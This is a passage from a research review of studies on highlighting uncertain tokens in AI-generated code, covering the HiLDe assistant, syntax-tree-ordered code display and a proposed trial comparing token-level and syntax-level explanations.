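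|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit. People were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, but the number of tests passed did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The time limit makes the results harder to interpret, because 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the first two conditions and 44% did in the third.

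Highlighting tokens that others had edited worked better than highlighting improbable tokens, because participants largely ignored highlights that didn't point to plausible mistakes. They left 74% of the improbable tokens unchanged when the tool highlighted them and 77% when it didn't. For the tokens that others had edited, highlighting lowered the share left unchanged from 54% to 35%.

One problem was to convert a number to base 7. Codex's solution added an unnecessary `0` to every answer. The probability-based method highlighted correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, while the edit-based method highlighted only the `0`. ASTrust would start from the same kind of probabilities as the first method. Grouping them by syntax node could make them easier to read, but it wouldn't add the missing information about the `0`.

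The edit-based highlights show that accurate locations can save time, but they are closer to an ideal than a usable tool because several people must fix the program first. Gros and Devanbu's probes predict which lines a repair would change, so they could supply similar highlights for new programs and would be worth testing in the same way.

Even an accurate highlight can mislead. Deleting the `0` makes the base 7 program pass the available tests, but one special case still fails. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights stopped at this point, compared with three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. They submitted the incomplete repair after an average of 6.8 minutes with edit-based highlights, 9.1 with probability-based highlights and 7.5 with none. The numbers are too small to prove that people relied too much on the highlights, but they are a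 reason to measure how well the final program works as well as how quickly people finish.

In interviews, participants also said they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete a token, replace it or add something. They preferred shading to exact probabilities, and most disliked a single score for the whole program because it didn't help them find the error. Syntax nodes are between tokens and whole programs in size, but Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test them.

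### Showing alternatives as well as doubts

HiLDe, a code completion assistant (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), addresses two of these problems by choosing its highlights more carefully and explaining what else the model could have written. In one example, the model completes a function that stores passwords and uses SHA-256, a hash function that is too fast to protect them well. HiLDe highlights SHA-256, lists alternatives the model could have written, such as MD5 and scrypt, and explains how each would change the program.

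HiLDe first has the model that writes the code generate several alternatives for each token and continue each one to the end of the line. A second language model then classifies each alternative by whether it would change how the program behaves, change only its style, or make it invalid. Finally, HiLDe adjusts the entropy at each token according to these classifications. This removes the highlight from a variable name with many harmless alternatives, and can add one to a token that the first model gave a high probability if it has an important alternative.

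In one study, 18 programmers, most of them students, used both HiLDe and an ordinary assistant for security-related tasks in Python and C. With HiLDe, they wrote significantly fewer vulnerabilities and caught and corrected significantly more. Distrusting the generated code wouldn't be enough to produce this result, because participants had to end up with a safer program.

The study compares two complete tools, so it can't show which part of HiLDe helped. The second model's explanations can mention security directly, and they might have worked just as well without any token probabilities. A useful control would let the same model review the finished code and suggest improvements. The researchers also chose tasks in which the code model was likely to write vulnerable code, so the benefit could be smaller in everyday programming.

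HiLDe doesn't group its highlights by syntax concept. Its results suggest that programmers benefit from knowing what a choice would change.

### Preferring a structure and understanding the code

The syntax tree can also help present code without any scores. *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that reveals a program in the order of its tree. For a Java loop, it first shows the empty frame `for ()`, then the starting value, the condition and the update, and finally the body.

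The study had 53 participants with at least basic Java experience. Each read three short programs: one appeared all at once, another character by character, and the other in tree order. They had 34 seconds per program, followed by two quizzes of seven questions, one from memory and one with the code visible.

An eye tracker recorded longer and more varied pauses with the tree order than with the character order. Several participants said the tree order showed them the scope or overall structure sooner. But average quiz scores were almost the same. When participants answered from memory, they averaged 4.36 with the tree order and 4.43 with the character order. With the code visible, the averages were 5.00 and 4.93, respectively.

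People can therefore like a syntax-based display, and read code differently because of it, without understanding the code measurably better. This is a reason for caution about CodeQ's finding that 78% of participants rated its syntax-based explanations as informative. But the tree order might help more with longer programs, and Su and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find a mistake.

### A trial that could settle the question

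None of these experiments compared syntax-level scores with token-level scores while people looked for real faults. A trial could do so with programs written by a current model, half of them correct and half faulty. The faulty ones should run but give wrong results. Participants should be able to run the code and use their usual tools.

Each person would work under four conditions, with different programs in each:

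| Condition | What the programmer sees |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The task and the code |
| Token-level | The same, with shading on improbable tokens |
| Syntax-level | The same, with the probabilities combined by syntax node and labelled by concept |
| Shuffled | The syntax-level display, with the scores moved to random nodes |

The token-level and syntax-level displays would use the same probabilities and shade the same amount of code, so only their grouping would differ. The shuffled display would show whether shading alone makes people read more carefully.

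Participants would first decide whether each program is correct, then mark the fault and repair it. The researchers would record how many faulty programs participants reject, how many correct ones they accept, whether they mark the right place, how long a working repair takes, and how confident they are. Tests hidden from participants would reveal incomplete repairs like the one in the base 7 problem.

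It would also help to ask people for a judgement before and after they see the explanation. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that, in experiments with other AI decision aids, explanations can make people rely on an answer whether or not it is right. Having people work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer reduced this effect but took more effort. A separate group could see the explanation immediately, to check whether making a first judgement changes the result.

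The trial would need more people than the earlier studies. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct judgements from 50% to 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 385 independent judgements per condition. If each person judged 20 programs, five per condition, that would take 77 people. The number would depend on how similar judgements are when they come from the same person or concern the same program.

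If the token-level and syntax-level displays improve on plain code by the same amount, the probabilities help but the syntax concepts add nothing. If only the syntax-level display improves on plain code, and it also improves on its shuffled version, the grouping itself is useful. The researchers could then compare the results for different kinds of fault, such as wrong operators and missing statements.
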